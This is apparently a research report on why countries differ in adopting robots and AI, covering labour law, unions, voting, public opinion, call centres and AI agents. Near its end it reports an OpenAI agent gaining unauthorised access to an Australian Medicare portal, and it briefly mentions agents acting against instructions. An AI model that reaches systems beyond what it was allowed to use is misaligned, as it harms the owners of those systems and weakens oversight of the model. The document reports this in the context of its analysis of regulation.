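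In the real data, the gap was clearly larger in high-turnover industries. Suppose one country scores half a point higher than another on the index, which runs from 0 to 6, and one industry's turnover rate is ten percentage points higher than another's. The results imply that the stricter country's shortfall in the share of firms using three or more technologies would be about 2 percentage points larger in the high-turnover industry. The estimate remained significant when the researchers added France and the Czech Republic, for which they had less data.

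The estimated effect of strict job protection law on whether firms used any AI at all was not significant and, in standardised terms, was less than half as large as the effect on extensive use. But its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one on extensive use, and the result became marginally significant with other measures of how much an industry depends on flexible staffing. Strict law may therefore discourage some firms from using AI at all, but the evidence is weak.

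#### Trying AI and reorganising around it

It makes sense that job protection would matter more for extensive use. A firm can try a chatbot without changing anyone's job, but using several AI systems often means reorganising work. The Dutch economics magazine ESB (2026) similarly argues that introducing AI often requires large employers to reassign tasks, retrain staff and sometimes restructure, which can be expensive when many people are involved.

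A separate survey of firms across OECD countries supports this explanation. The European Commission working paper *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026) reports that stricter employment protection is associated with less adoption of AI and other technologies that require restructuring. The link is weaker for digital tools that firms can add one at a time, and the pattern is strongest among large, established firms. Like the industry comparison, this association does not prove that the law is the cause.

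Job protection could also help AI to spread. Employers have more reason to train people who are likely to stay, and Henseke found that AI use rises more steeply with exposure in countries where more workers receive training. Cette and colleagues mention this possibility, but their main estimate compares industries with similar levels of computing skills and training. That estimate therefore leaves out most of any benefit that comes through such training, and may overstate the harm from job protection.

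The evidence on dismissal law is more consistent for AI than for robots. Both new studies suggest that strict law reduces AI use, while studies of robots disagree about whether it raises or lowers adoption. The AI findings justify a somewhat lower forecast for how extensively firms use AI in countries with strict rules, especially for large firms and high-turnover industries. They give little reason to lower the forecast for the share of firms that use any AI.

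### Unions and works councils

None of these results shows that unions slow AI adoption. Dismissal law protects employees whether or not they belong to a union, and it can be fairly weak where unions are strong. In Denmark, employers can dismiss workers relatively easily, but about two-thirds of employees are union members. Danish firms also use AI more than firms in any other EU country. Strong unions and high AI use can therefore go together, although one country is not enough to show that unions help adoption.

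Comparing industries doesn't settle the question either, because it removes all national differences, including those in union strength. Unions could still affect the estimate if countries with strict dismissal law also had unions that resisted AI most in high-turnover industries. This probably explains little of the result, since unions are usually weak in high-turnover industries such as hotels and restaurants.

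Collective agreements and employee representation may increase the number of robots, but no one has tested whether they affect national differences in AI use. Belloc, Burdin and Landini found a link between works councils and AI, but only for individual workplaces and before generative AI became common. Henseke's measure of employee influence doesn't cover unions or works councils.

There is also less reason to expect unions to speed up AI adoption the way they may have sped up robot adoption. Under the holdup argument, firms buy robots to depend less on workers who could strike, but a firm that subscribes to a chatbot still needs employees to use it. A direct test would repeat the industry comparison, replacing dismissal law with the share of workers covered by collective agreements.

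## Public attitudes and political opposition, from robots to AI

Labour law and unions affect how employers use AI, but opposition can also come from voters, customers and rival industries. Opposition does not always slow a technology down. During the Luddite risings of 1811–13, British workers smashed textile machines, and the government sent 12,000 troops to stop them. Frey, Berger and Chen point out in *Political Machinery* (2018) that the machines spread anyway because the government thought they were vital to the country's trade.

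### When an older industry can delay a newer one

Opponents have a better chance when politicians take their side. Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, looked for signs of this in data on 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. They reasoned that a new technology gives people a reason to lobby against it only when it competes with an older one. Owners of sailing ships, for example, had a reason to lobby against steamships.

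If lobbying slows adoption, countries whose institutions make it easy for politicians to protect an industry should lag much more in adopting technologies that replace an older one than in adopting those with no predecessor. If these countries lag only because they also tend to have more poverty or worse schools, the lag should be about the same for both kinds of technology.

Comin and Hobijn found that every relevant institution had a significantly larger effect on technologies with a competing predecessor. This fits their earlier finding that countries with effective legislatures adopted technologies more slowly. However, they inferred lobbying from adoption patterns and did not observe it directly.

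The theory helps explain why no industry campaigned against industrial robots. Car makers owned the older machinery and also bought the robots, so switching did not threaten them. Their workers had more to lose, but could oppose robots only through their unions or their votes.

### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. They estimated how exposed each of 192 regions was to robots by adding up, across industries,

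share of the region's workers in the industry × new robots per worker in that industry nationally

If 10% of a region's workers make cars, and the country's car makers add 20 robots per 1,000 workers, the car industry contributes 2 robots per 1,000 workers to the region's exposure. The researchers used employment from before the sample period, so robots added during it could not have affected the industry mix used in the calculation.

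Radical-right parties, whose average vote share was 5.7%, gained an extra 1.8 percentage points where exposure to robots over the two years before an election was one standard deviation higher. This estimate uses robot purchases by the same industries in other countries as an instrument. Without the instrument, the effect is about 0.8 points. Anelli and his co-authors expected the simpler estimate to be too low, because firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may be more content with mainstream parties.

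They also examined the votes of about 100,000 individuals. A person's current job is a poor guide to whether robots have harmed them, because a car worker who lost a job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant would appear safe. So the researchers used each person's age, sex, education and region to predict the job they would probably have had in the early 1990s. People whose predicted jobs were easier to automate were more likely to vote for the radical right. One standard deviation more exposure to automation raised the probability by 1.3 or 2.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers scored the jobs. These people were also less satisfied with their government and felt less able to influence politics.

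Education affects both this measure of exposure and people's political values, so it could confound the result. Adjusting for values and occupational class reduced the larger estimate by about a quarter, but it remained clearly positive. In a later version of the study, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 points more likely to vote for the radical right than those at the 25th, according to Bocconi University.

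The study compares people and regions voting in the same national election, so it cannot show why the radical right is stronger in some countries than in others. Robot numbers alone explain this poorly. Germany has long had more robots than any other Western European country, but it had no large radical-right party until after 2013, whereas France has had one since the 1980s.

#### Evidence from Austria and West Germany

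Single-country studies disagree about the effect. Bekhtiar (2025) finds that the decline of manufacturing jobs explains about a third of the far right's gains in Austria between 1995 and 2019, and attributes the job losses about equally to trade and automation.

Schöll and Kurer (2023), in *How technological change affects regional voting patterns*, found the opposite effect in 324 West German counties. Where robots and computer technology spread faster, voters moved towards socially progressive parties. These counties lost factory jobs but gained at least as many in services and skilled office work, where people tend to hold more progressive views. They accept that workers directly threatened by automation may turn to the radical right, but in West Germany the change in the mix of jobs outweighed that effect.

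The result for robots depends on using the logarithm of the number of robots per thousand employees. Using the number itself, which gives more weight to the few counties with very many robots, reverses the result and links robots to more support for conservative and right-authoritarian parties. The German study is therefore better evidence for the claim that new jobs can offset a backlash than for the claim that they usually do.

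### The 2016 American election

Frey, Berger and Chen asked whether robots had helped Donald Trump win the presidency. They compared the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 across 3,108 counties. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its industries and the number of robots those industries added nationally between 2011 and 2015. The table shows how much one more robot per thousand workers added to the Republican share.

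| Method | Percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Controls for population, jobs, industry and trade | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| The same, comparing counties within each state | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Within states, with 1980 employment as the instrument | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Within states, with 1980 employment and European robot adoption as the instrument | 6.8 | 5.9 |

The researchers prefer the estimate of 1.3. They calculated that Trump would have lost Michigan if exposure to robots had been 10% lower. If it had been 95% lower, he would also have lost Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Hillary Clinton would have become president. But Trump won Michigan by fewer than 11,000 votes, so almost anything that helped him there could have decided the state. The last estimate in the table is too imprecise to use, because European robot adoption barely predicts American exposure when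 the comparison is within states.

Lost jobs alone cannot explain an effect of 1.3 points. Anelli and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that each extra robot in an American area eliminates about six jobs. One more robot per thousand workers would therefore displace about six workers in every thousand, while the voting estimate implies that Trump gained 13 votes in every thousand. Even if every displaced worker had switched to Trump, that would explain less than half of his gain. Either robots influenced many people who kept their jobs, or the measure of exposure also reflects other troubles in manufacturing areas.

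The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed without the robots. But a factory that doesn't automate may close, and Schöll and Kurer cite research suggesting that this is often more realistic than assuming it would carry on as before.

### Safety nets and the choice of whom to blame

Weak safety nets are a doubtful predictor of political backlash against automation. In *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, Gingrich (2019) used 20 rounds of an international survey and found that workers exposed to technological change were more likely to vote for right-wing populists, but also for the mainstream left. Differences in how countries compensated these workers, such as through early retirement, had a limited effect on their votes. Where spending and labour regulation did matter, they were associated with more left-wing and right-populist voting among affected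 workers.

The parties that benefited campaigned mostly against imports and immigration, not robots. By April 2020, Trump had mentioned automation, robots or technology in 29 tweets and trade or tariffs in at least 528, according to Chaudoin and Mangini (2021). Some Americans did blame technology for job losses. In a 2014 survey cited by Frey, Berger and Chen, 35% of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work but able to work said being replaced by technology was a reason, and 32% mentioned jobs moving overseas. In 2017, 58% of American adults wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines.

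Anelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why this concern did not become a campaign against robots. People find it hard to tell the effects of automation from those of trade, and they tend to prefer protection from imports even when technology caused the job losses. In one experiment, participants chose to lay off more immigrants when told that automation was the reason for the layoffs. Adoption can also weaken the organisations best placed to resist it. Factory automation reduced the membership of unions, which had connected manual workers to left-wing parties. *Unions and robots* similarly found that members of the US Congress became less likely to vote with unions as robots spread in their districts.

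None of these studies shows that the votes slowed the spread of robots. Tariffs may even have sped it up, since a firm that brings production back to a high-wage country has a strong reason to automate.

### Attitudes to robots in Europe and Japan

Europeans' opinion of robots worsened as robots became more common. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel analysed interviews with 80,396 people in 27 EU countries in 2012, 2014 and 2017. On a scale from 0 to 9, the average view of robots fell from 6.2 to 5.8. Comfort with having a robot assist at work fell from 5.1 to 4.2, and nearly all of that drop came after 2014. Comfort with surgery by a robot rose slightly from a low level. Gnambs and Appel suggest that people think mainly about the benefits of a technology when it is distant, and more about its drawbacks as it gets closer.

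People in Denmark and Sweden, which both have many robots, had the most favourable views of robots in 2017. But opinion in Sweden fell by about twice the average, while it hardly changed in Italy or Portugal. Differences between countries accounted for only 5% of the variation in attitudes. The rest was between people in the same country, with men and better-educated people more positive. People in countries with more over-65s viewed robots more favourably, although a person's own age made almost no difference.

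#### Does culture explain Japan's robots?

Evidence is mixed on whether Japanese people are unusually fond of robots, a popular explanation for why Japan has so many. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots, but tests of unconscious associations showed that both groups associated humans more strongly than robots with pleasant things. By contrast, *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK* (Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn) found in an online survey that British people felt more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese people did.

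University staff and online volunteers may not represent their countries, and attitudes to humanoid robots may have little to do with the welding arms that factories buy. Even a real difference in attitudes could result from adoption, since people in Japan have lived with robots for longer.

Germany has slightly more robots per manufacturing employee than Japan, though it has no reputation for loving them. Japan has also been slow to take up generative AI, so any cultural enthusiasm for intelligent machines does not extend to chatbots. Japan's ageing population and large car and electronics industries are enough to explain its use of robots, though they don't rule out a special attitude towards them.

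### Concern about AI and use of AI

In a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 16% were more excited than concerned, according to Poushter, Fagan and Corichi's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025). Concern was highest in the US and Italy, at about half of adults, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

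| Country | More concerned than excited, 2025 (%) | Workers using generative AI for work (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 43 |
| Italy | 50 | 26 |
| South Korea | 16 | 52 |

Americans are as worried about AI as Italians but use it far more. Encouragement from employers, which is twice as common in the US, explains this gap better than public opinion does. South Korea fits the idea that trust leads to use, but its figure for use comes from a different survey and is not strictly comparable with the other two.

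Japan is an exception in the other direction. Japanese respondents have repeatedly been among the least nervous about AI in international polls, yet people in Japan use it much less than Americans or South Koreans do. Indifference seems to limit use at least as much as worry does.

Changes over time also count against a simple link between concern and use. The share of US adults concerned about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026), while generative AI went from almost no users to more than two-fifths of workers. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows that young adults, who use AI more than older people, have become more worried and less excited about it. They may worry because they use AI and can see what it does, or because more of them are looking for a first job.

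Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness about AI were almost equally common, and that the same people often felt both. Attitudes shifted suddenly around the release of ChatGPT and have moved little since, while use has grown several times over. National opinion therefore deserves little weight in a forecast of adoption, but it may be more useful for predicting which governments will regulate AI.

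### Organised opposition in four countries

People can give their opinions in polls, but organised groups can also strike, sue or change the law. The table compares four countries with very different labour institutions.

| Country | Employees covered by collective agreements | Main means of opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 12% | Strikes and state laws | Strict terms in film and television, little elsewhere |
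| Germany | About half | Works council approval | Limits on monitoring, no general veto |
| France | Almost all | Consultation and the courts | Delays |
| South Korea | About 15% | Company unions and parliament | Information rights at Hyundai, a reversal in schools |

Although American unions are weak in most of the economy, they won the most detailed restrictions on generative AI. In 2023 screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and film and television actors for 118, with AI among the main issues. Under the writers' agreement, studios cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them if any material they are given was generated by it. The actors' agreement requires consent and payment for digital copies of performers. Both agreements allow studios to use AI but give writers and actors some control over its use and a share of the gains.

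These unions represent almost everyone in their occupations and bargain with all the large studios together, so a strike can halt production. Unions have had less success seeking general laws. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Since 2021 councils have also had the right to bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense. But in January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to let a council stop employees from using ChatGPT. The employees used it in their web browsers through their own accounts, so the employer could not see what they did with it. The council would have a much stronger case against a system that the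 employer bought and that recorded each worker's activity.

French companies must consult their works councils about new technology, but the councils cannot veto it. One company was already testing AI tools with staff before it had finished consulting, and in February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered it to suspend the tools until the consultation was complete. A company can avoid such a delay by consulting earlier.

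AI use at work barely grew in Germany and France between mid-2025 and early 2026, and it grew just as slowly in Italy. These procedures could be one reason for the slow growth in Germany and France, but workplace representatives in Italy have much weaker rights than German works councils. The slow growth is therefore little evidence that works councils hold back AI adoption.

South Korea had the least concern about AI in the 25-country survey, but it has seen some of the most effective opposition. In August 2026, Hyundai's union won a promise of information about new technologies. Teachers' unions and parents campaigned against AI textbooks that schools began using in March 2025, and in August 2025 parliament removed the books' official textbook status, so schools could choose not to use them. The critics objected mainly to screen time, errors and a rushed introduction. People who are comfortable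 with AI in general can still reject a particular use of it, especially one the government imposes.

In all four countries, opponents have changed the terms on which particular employers or institutions use AI, but none of these disputes has visibly lowered national adoption.

### Complaints that are not about jobs

Much of the anger about AI is not about jobs, and different complaints would affect adoption differently. Authors, artists and publishers object to AI companies training models on their work without permission. If they win, AI companies may have to pay for licences and may pass some of the cost on to customers. Licence fees would settle this complaint, but AI could still affect jobs just as much.

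People who live near planned data centres worry about electricity prices, water and noise. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre, but the developer continued with the project outside the city's control. Offices in Tucson can use AI that runs on computers elsewhere, so local opposition of this kind would slow adoption only if it spread widely enough to make computing power scarce. The shortage would then affect users in many countries.

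Fears about privacy and safety can affect adoption more directly, because regulators can block a product. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and the service returned after about four weeks. Such a short interruption cannot explain why Italians still use AI less three years later. Safety problems, including AI agents acting against instructions, could also lead developers to delay a new model everywhere. That would slow leading and lagging countries alike and might leave their ranking unchanged.

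In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), more people trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trusted the US or China. General questions about concern combine all these worries, so a high level of concern does not mean that a country's workers are about to resist AI.

### How well the old predictors fit AI

Local job loss was the best predictor of the reaction to robots, at least within countries. A car plant may employ a large share of a town's workers, so everyone there notices when it cuts jobs. The kind of place also seems to matter. *Where the Industrial-Hub Effect Holds*, an online replication of a 2026 study by Kim and Pelc, describes evidence that job losses in places known for a particular industry raised the Republican vote, while equal losses elsewhere did not.

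The workers most exposed to AI are more often graduates in large cities with many kinds of employer than the workers most exposed to robots were. If a thousand translators and junior programmers lose work across London or Paris, no single town declines as a result. Bick and colleagues' data on AI also do not yet show the kind of job loss that predicted votes in the robot studies.

Education may protect against a populist reaction less than it once did. Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, used a survey of people in 27 OECD countries on whether they thought a robot, software or AI was likely to replace their job within five years. Graduates who thought so were more likely to support right-wing populist parties and less likely to support the left. Their views on social policy explained only a small part of the difference.

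The survey took place in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, so it reflects earlier worries about technology. People who already distrust the political system may be more pessimistic about their jobs, so the survey cannot show which attitude came first. Still, it suggests that exposed graduates might react as exposed factory workers did.

In an older EU survey described in *Digital divide, skills and perceptions on digitalisation in the European Union*, 87.5% of the least educated feared that robots and AI would take people's jobs, a share over 20 percentage points higher than among graduates. The gap was smaller for people's own jobs, which 48% of the least educated and 45% of graduates thought a robot could do.

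AI could also undo the effect that Schöll and Kurer found in West Germany, because many of the occupations that grew there are among those most exposed to AI. If AI reduces hiring in those occupations, there may be no similar growth in new jobs to offset the reaction of workers who lose out.

Concentrated losses remain a good predictor of organised opposition, if we count losses concentrated in an occupation as well as in a place. Screenwriters live mainly around two American cities, but their power comes from sharing a union and an employer association. Licensed professions, like the older industries in Comin and Hobijn's theory, can ask legislatures to protect them, and they can present the request as a matter of safety. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy but still let licensed therapists use it for administrative work. The risk to patients may well justify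 the law, but the law also protects therapists from a cheaper competitor.

Doctors, lawyers and teachers are better placed to delay AI than customer service workers or freelance illustrators, whose jobs may be just as exposed. People looking for a first job are in the weakest position, because firms that adopt AI may hire fewer of them, as German manufacturers did when they adopted robots. Without a job, these people cannot strike or elect a works council, so they are more likely to express any opposition by voting.

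## AI agents installed by employers

A worker can start using a chatbot in a web browser without asking anyone. But usually only the employer can set up an AI agent that processes refunds, because this requires giving the agent access to the company's customer records and payment system, and deciding who is liable for a wrong refund and what the staff who used to process refunds will do instead.

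An agent that takes over a whole process is more like a welding robot or a self-checkout till than like a chatbot, in that it can work without the enthusiasm of existing staff. If the comparison holds, high wages should speed up adoption, and the age of existing staff should matter less than it does for chatbots. Employment protection should matter more, since it seems to reduce extensive use of AI more than it reduces firms' first experiments.

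This is only a hypothesis. It would look doubtful if people in ordinary office jobs set up agents for themselves as readily as they took up chatbots, or if agents spread fastest among freelancers and tiny firms, which have little to reorganise.

### Agents that workers set up themselves

Programmers, who can often install tools for AI agents on their own, already provide some evidence against the hypothesis. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 publicly available tools that let agents use other software, such as a calendar or a web browser. Packages for software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

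*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) scores occupations by how closely their tasks match the agent configurations that people publish on the code-sharing site GitHub. Better-paid occupations score higher, but occupations that require a bachelor's degree score no higher than those that require only a high school education, which suggests that interest in agents extends beyond highly educated workers. Scores depend most on whether current AI tools can handle the occupation's tasks. However, a match doesn't show that people in the occupation use agents, since a programmer may have written the configuration for a bookkeeping agent that no bookkeeper uses.

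How much AI is used at work depends heavily on whether the employer or the worker decides to use it. In an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, customer service staff who were given an AI assistant used it in only 21.5% of chats, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). Newer staff used it more, and everyone used it less when handling several chats at once. If Alibaba had instead installed an agent that answered customers first, the staff could not have chosen whether to use it.

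### How much work agents could take over

In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) estimated how much of the world's work people could hand over to the agents available in October 2026. They had two language models rate 18,796 tasks, then weighted the ratings by employment in 146 countries. Agents could do at least a substantial part of the tasks that take up 35.2% of working time, but could complete without help only tasks that take up 2.5%. Full delegation was most common for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

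The ratings also record what stops an agent from finishing a task. The obstacle may be physical, a need for personal trust, a law requiring a human to sign, or a lack of access to the necessary systems. Employers can often provide that access, and legislatures can change who has to sign, so agents could take on more tasks even without better AI models.

Agents could at least partly do 48.7% of work in high-income countries, 31.0% in middle-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones. The share is about five percentage points higher with each doubling of a country's income per person. Poorer countries have more farm, craft and manual jobs, which agents without bodies cannot do.

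Across 101 countries, this measure has a correlation of 0.86 with use of Anthropic's Claude per working-age adult. The correlation is weak evidence that agents will spread in the same places as chatbots, because much of this use does not involve agents, and countries with more office work should score higher on both measures regardless of who decides to adopt agents.

### Agent use by country

No official survey yet gives rates of agent use that can be compared across countries. The OECD (2026) reports that 20.2% of firms in its member countries used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023. In the US, the share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. These figures cover AI of any kind, not just agents. A separate OECD survey of more than 2,000 small and mid-sized firms in 12 countries found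 that some were experimenting with agents, but the sample is not representative.

Google Cloud surveyed 3,466 senior executives in 24 countries, and 52% said their organisations used AI agents (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud study says 52% of firms use AI agents*). IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* describes another survey, in which only about two in ten organisations were expanding their use of coding agents. Google Cloud sells agents, and its figure counts any use in large organisations. Neither figure can replace a national adoption rate.

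Stein's data on downloads from November 2024 to October 2025 allow a rough comparison of countries. They cover 528 packages of tools that let agents act. The last column below shows each country's share of downloads divided by its approximate population.

| Country | Share of downloads (%) | Downloads per person (US = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5 | 5.7 |
| United States | 50 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2.3 | 0.3 |
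| Japan | Under 2 | Under 0.12 |
| China | 5 | 0.02 |

Western Europe as a whole accounted for about 20%. The figures come from a software library used mainly in the West, which probably explains much of China's low score. Singapore's score may be too high because it has many data centres, where computers can download packages automatically. Stein also could not see whether people used the tools they downloaded.

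South Korea is well ahead of Japan in using AI agents, as it is with chatbots, although both countries have many robots. This counts mildly against using robot adoption to forecast agent adoption. However, the agent tools are mostly for programmers, who are the workers least likely to need their employer's help to start using them.

AI developers' own figures also provide little information about agents in insurance offices or call centres. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that coding made up over half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. A country with low overall use can therefore still have many programmers using AI.

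### Call centres

In a call centre, the employer decides whether a customer first reaches a person or an AI agent. Many enquiries are also short, and short tasks are the ones AI agents can most often complete alone. If employer-led adoption affects jobs anywhere, it should affect them in call centres.

The number of people working in call centres worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the latest year-on-year fall was the steepest.

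The decline began in high-income countries. In the US, the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures cited by Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that job advertisements for customer service are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, although job advertisements overall are above theirs.

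The Philippines has had the opposite experience so far. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry association says contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers that year. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites industry data in which Philippine call centre jobs grew every year from 2016 to 2025.

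These figures are consistent with Revelio's, since one country's workforce can grow while the world total falls. The 1.9 million also includes people who do accounts, IT and other work besides answering calls.

#### Wages and offshoring

An agent saves less where the people it replaces earn less. The yearly cost of handling N enquiries with an agent is

N × [a + (1 − s) × h] + F

Here a is the agent's cost per enquiry, s is the share of enquiries it resolves, h is the cost of having a person handle an enquiry, and F is the yearly cost of connecting the agent to the firm's systems and supervising it. Suppose a firm has a million enquiries a year, a is €0.50, F is €1 million, and h is €6 at home and €2 offshore. These invented figures give the following yearly costs.

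| Millions of euros a year | People only | Agent resolves 50% | Agent resolves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre at home | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Call centre offshore | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

In this example, an agent that resolves half of the enquiries saves money at home but not offshore, where it must resolve more than 75% to be worth installing. A firm that still answers its calls at home would save more by sending them all abroad and using no agent. Rich countries therefore lose jobs first, and offshore centres can keep growing.

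Growth in the Philippines is therefore weak evidence that its call centres are safe. A World Bank report found that two-thirds of Philippine firms exporting digital services were introducing AI, but only a quarter had seen their mix of jobs change, according to Manila Bulletin (2025). CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation had begun to replace tasks in both countries by June 2026.

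#### Language

AI can also make offshoring easier. Automatic translation of listings on the shopping site eBay raised international exports by 17.5%, according to research described by Fortune (2026). The economist Emma Harrington suggests something similar may now be happening to labour. For example, a Japanese company might be able to use foreign staff who speak no Japanese.

But better translation would also make fluent English less of an advantage for countries that have built an industry on it. Speaking English has not protected Jamaica, which is trying to win back 10,000 outsourcing jobs, according to Manoj Sharma's *How Jamaica Plans to Win Back 10K BPO Jobs* (2026).

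#### Dismissal rules

Call centres can usually shrink without dismissing many people because so many leave anyway. If 30% of staff left each year, a centre that stopped hiring would shrink by 5.3% in just over two months. Strict dismissal law may therefore delay AI agents less in call centres than in offices where people stay for decades. In Europe generally, however, strict law seems to reduce AI use most in industries with high turnover, and no study has tested call centres separately.

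Offshoring further weakens the law's effect. About 75% of the Philippine industry's clients are in the US. An American bank that installs an agent can let its contract with a Manila call centre expire without dismissing its own employees. The people who lose work cannot vote in American elections or join the bank's union, so the country that adopts the agent may see little backlash.

Revelio found that half of the call centre workers in middle-income countries who moved to other jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% went into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher.

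#### Customers' acceptance

Customers can limit how many enquiries an AI agent resolves by asking for a person or taking their business elsewhere. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used AI to do the work of about 700 customer service staff. Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry* reports that this saved money but had mixed results. The company later began recruiting people again. Some American firms have brought calls back from abroad, and Contact Center Pipeline says the main reason is that they now compete on customer service. No good data show whether customers accept AI agents more readily in some countries than in others.

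#### How far AI is the cause

Offshoring cannot explain the whole decline, because it moves jobs between countries and Revelio finds a fall in the world total. A weak economy is also an unlikely explanation. In middle-income countries, call centre employment moved in line with other office employment until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing.

That comparison does not rule out causes specific to call centres. Customers were already moving to apps and websites where they could change a booking or check a balance themselves, and some firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. The timing also suggests that AI agents were not the only cause, since employment peaked in December 2023, when few firms had AI that could complete a customer's request.

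Managers attribute fairly few job cuts to AI. In Gartner's *Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025), a survey of 321 customer service leaders, 20% reported cutting staff because of AI, while 55% said they had kept staffing stable while handling more customers. But if a fifth of equally large employers each cut a quarter of their staff and the rest changed nothing, total employment would fall by 5%, close to the actual decline.

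AI can also reduce hiring without replacing anyone. Stanford researchers found that an AI assistant raised customer service workers' hourly output by 14%, according to Outsource Accelerator. With that gain, a centre needs about 12% fewer people to handle the same number of enquiries. AI is therefore probably a substantial cause of the decline, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate reliably how large its share is, or how much of it comes from agents rather than simpler tools.

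More cuts seem likely. Revelio reports that TP, one of the largest call centre operators, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other measures. The head of TaskUs, a competitor, has said that agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

### Harm outside the firm: the Australian case

A faulty cash machine mostly harms the bank and its customers, and a faulty self-checkout mostly harms the shop, but an agent with internet access can harm an organisation that never bought it or agreed to its use. The three older technologies are therefore of little help in predicting how the public will react to this kind of harm.

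In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says it discovered the breach in August, and it told the government in September. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the company said the agent's actions were unintended and compromised no private information. The incident was one of at least four such breaches of Australian government websites.

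Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. The government's review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the incident mattered less for its immediate effects than for revealing the country's lack of preparation.

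In November, Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Developers of the most advanced models would have to meet safety standards to operate in Australia, and would have to quickly report incidents in which their systems misbehave, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The regulator could fine companies that refuse independent checks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider changing criminal law. One option is to make it an offence for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

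Australia had announced national AI standards in July, in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*, before the government knew about the breach. It had also set up an online safety regulator in 2015 and banned children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. This record of regulating technology companies helps explain the response better than Australia's unions or the age of its population do. But Australia is only one country, and a fair test would compare how several governments respond to similar incidents.

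#### Possible effects on adoption

The agent belonged to OpenAI, not to an employer, and the planned standards mainly concern developers. The standards could still affect employers, because developers might release new models later in Australia or charge more to cover the cost of complying. But independent testing might reassure firms that have held back because they don't trust agents.

Liability could matter more than the standards. Suppose an agent saves a firm €100,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing €5 million of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is €50,000 a year, so a firm that had to pay for it would lose half its gain. If the chance were 2%, the firm would gain nothing on average. If the developer were liable instead, the firm would have more reason to install the agent, although the developer would probably charge more for it.

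The incident could also slow data centre construction. OpenAI and Anthropic both have partners planning large data centres in Australia that still need government approval. Experts told Reuters that planners may now give more weight to whether the companies benefit the community. As with the data centre that Tucson rejected, a delay would not by itself keep agents out of local offices.

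## Making and testing a forecast

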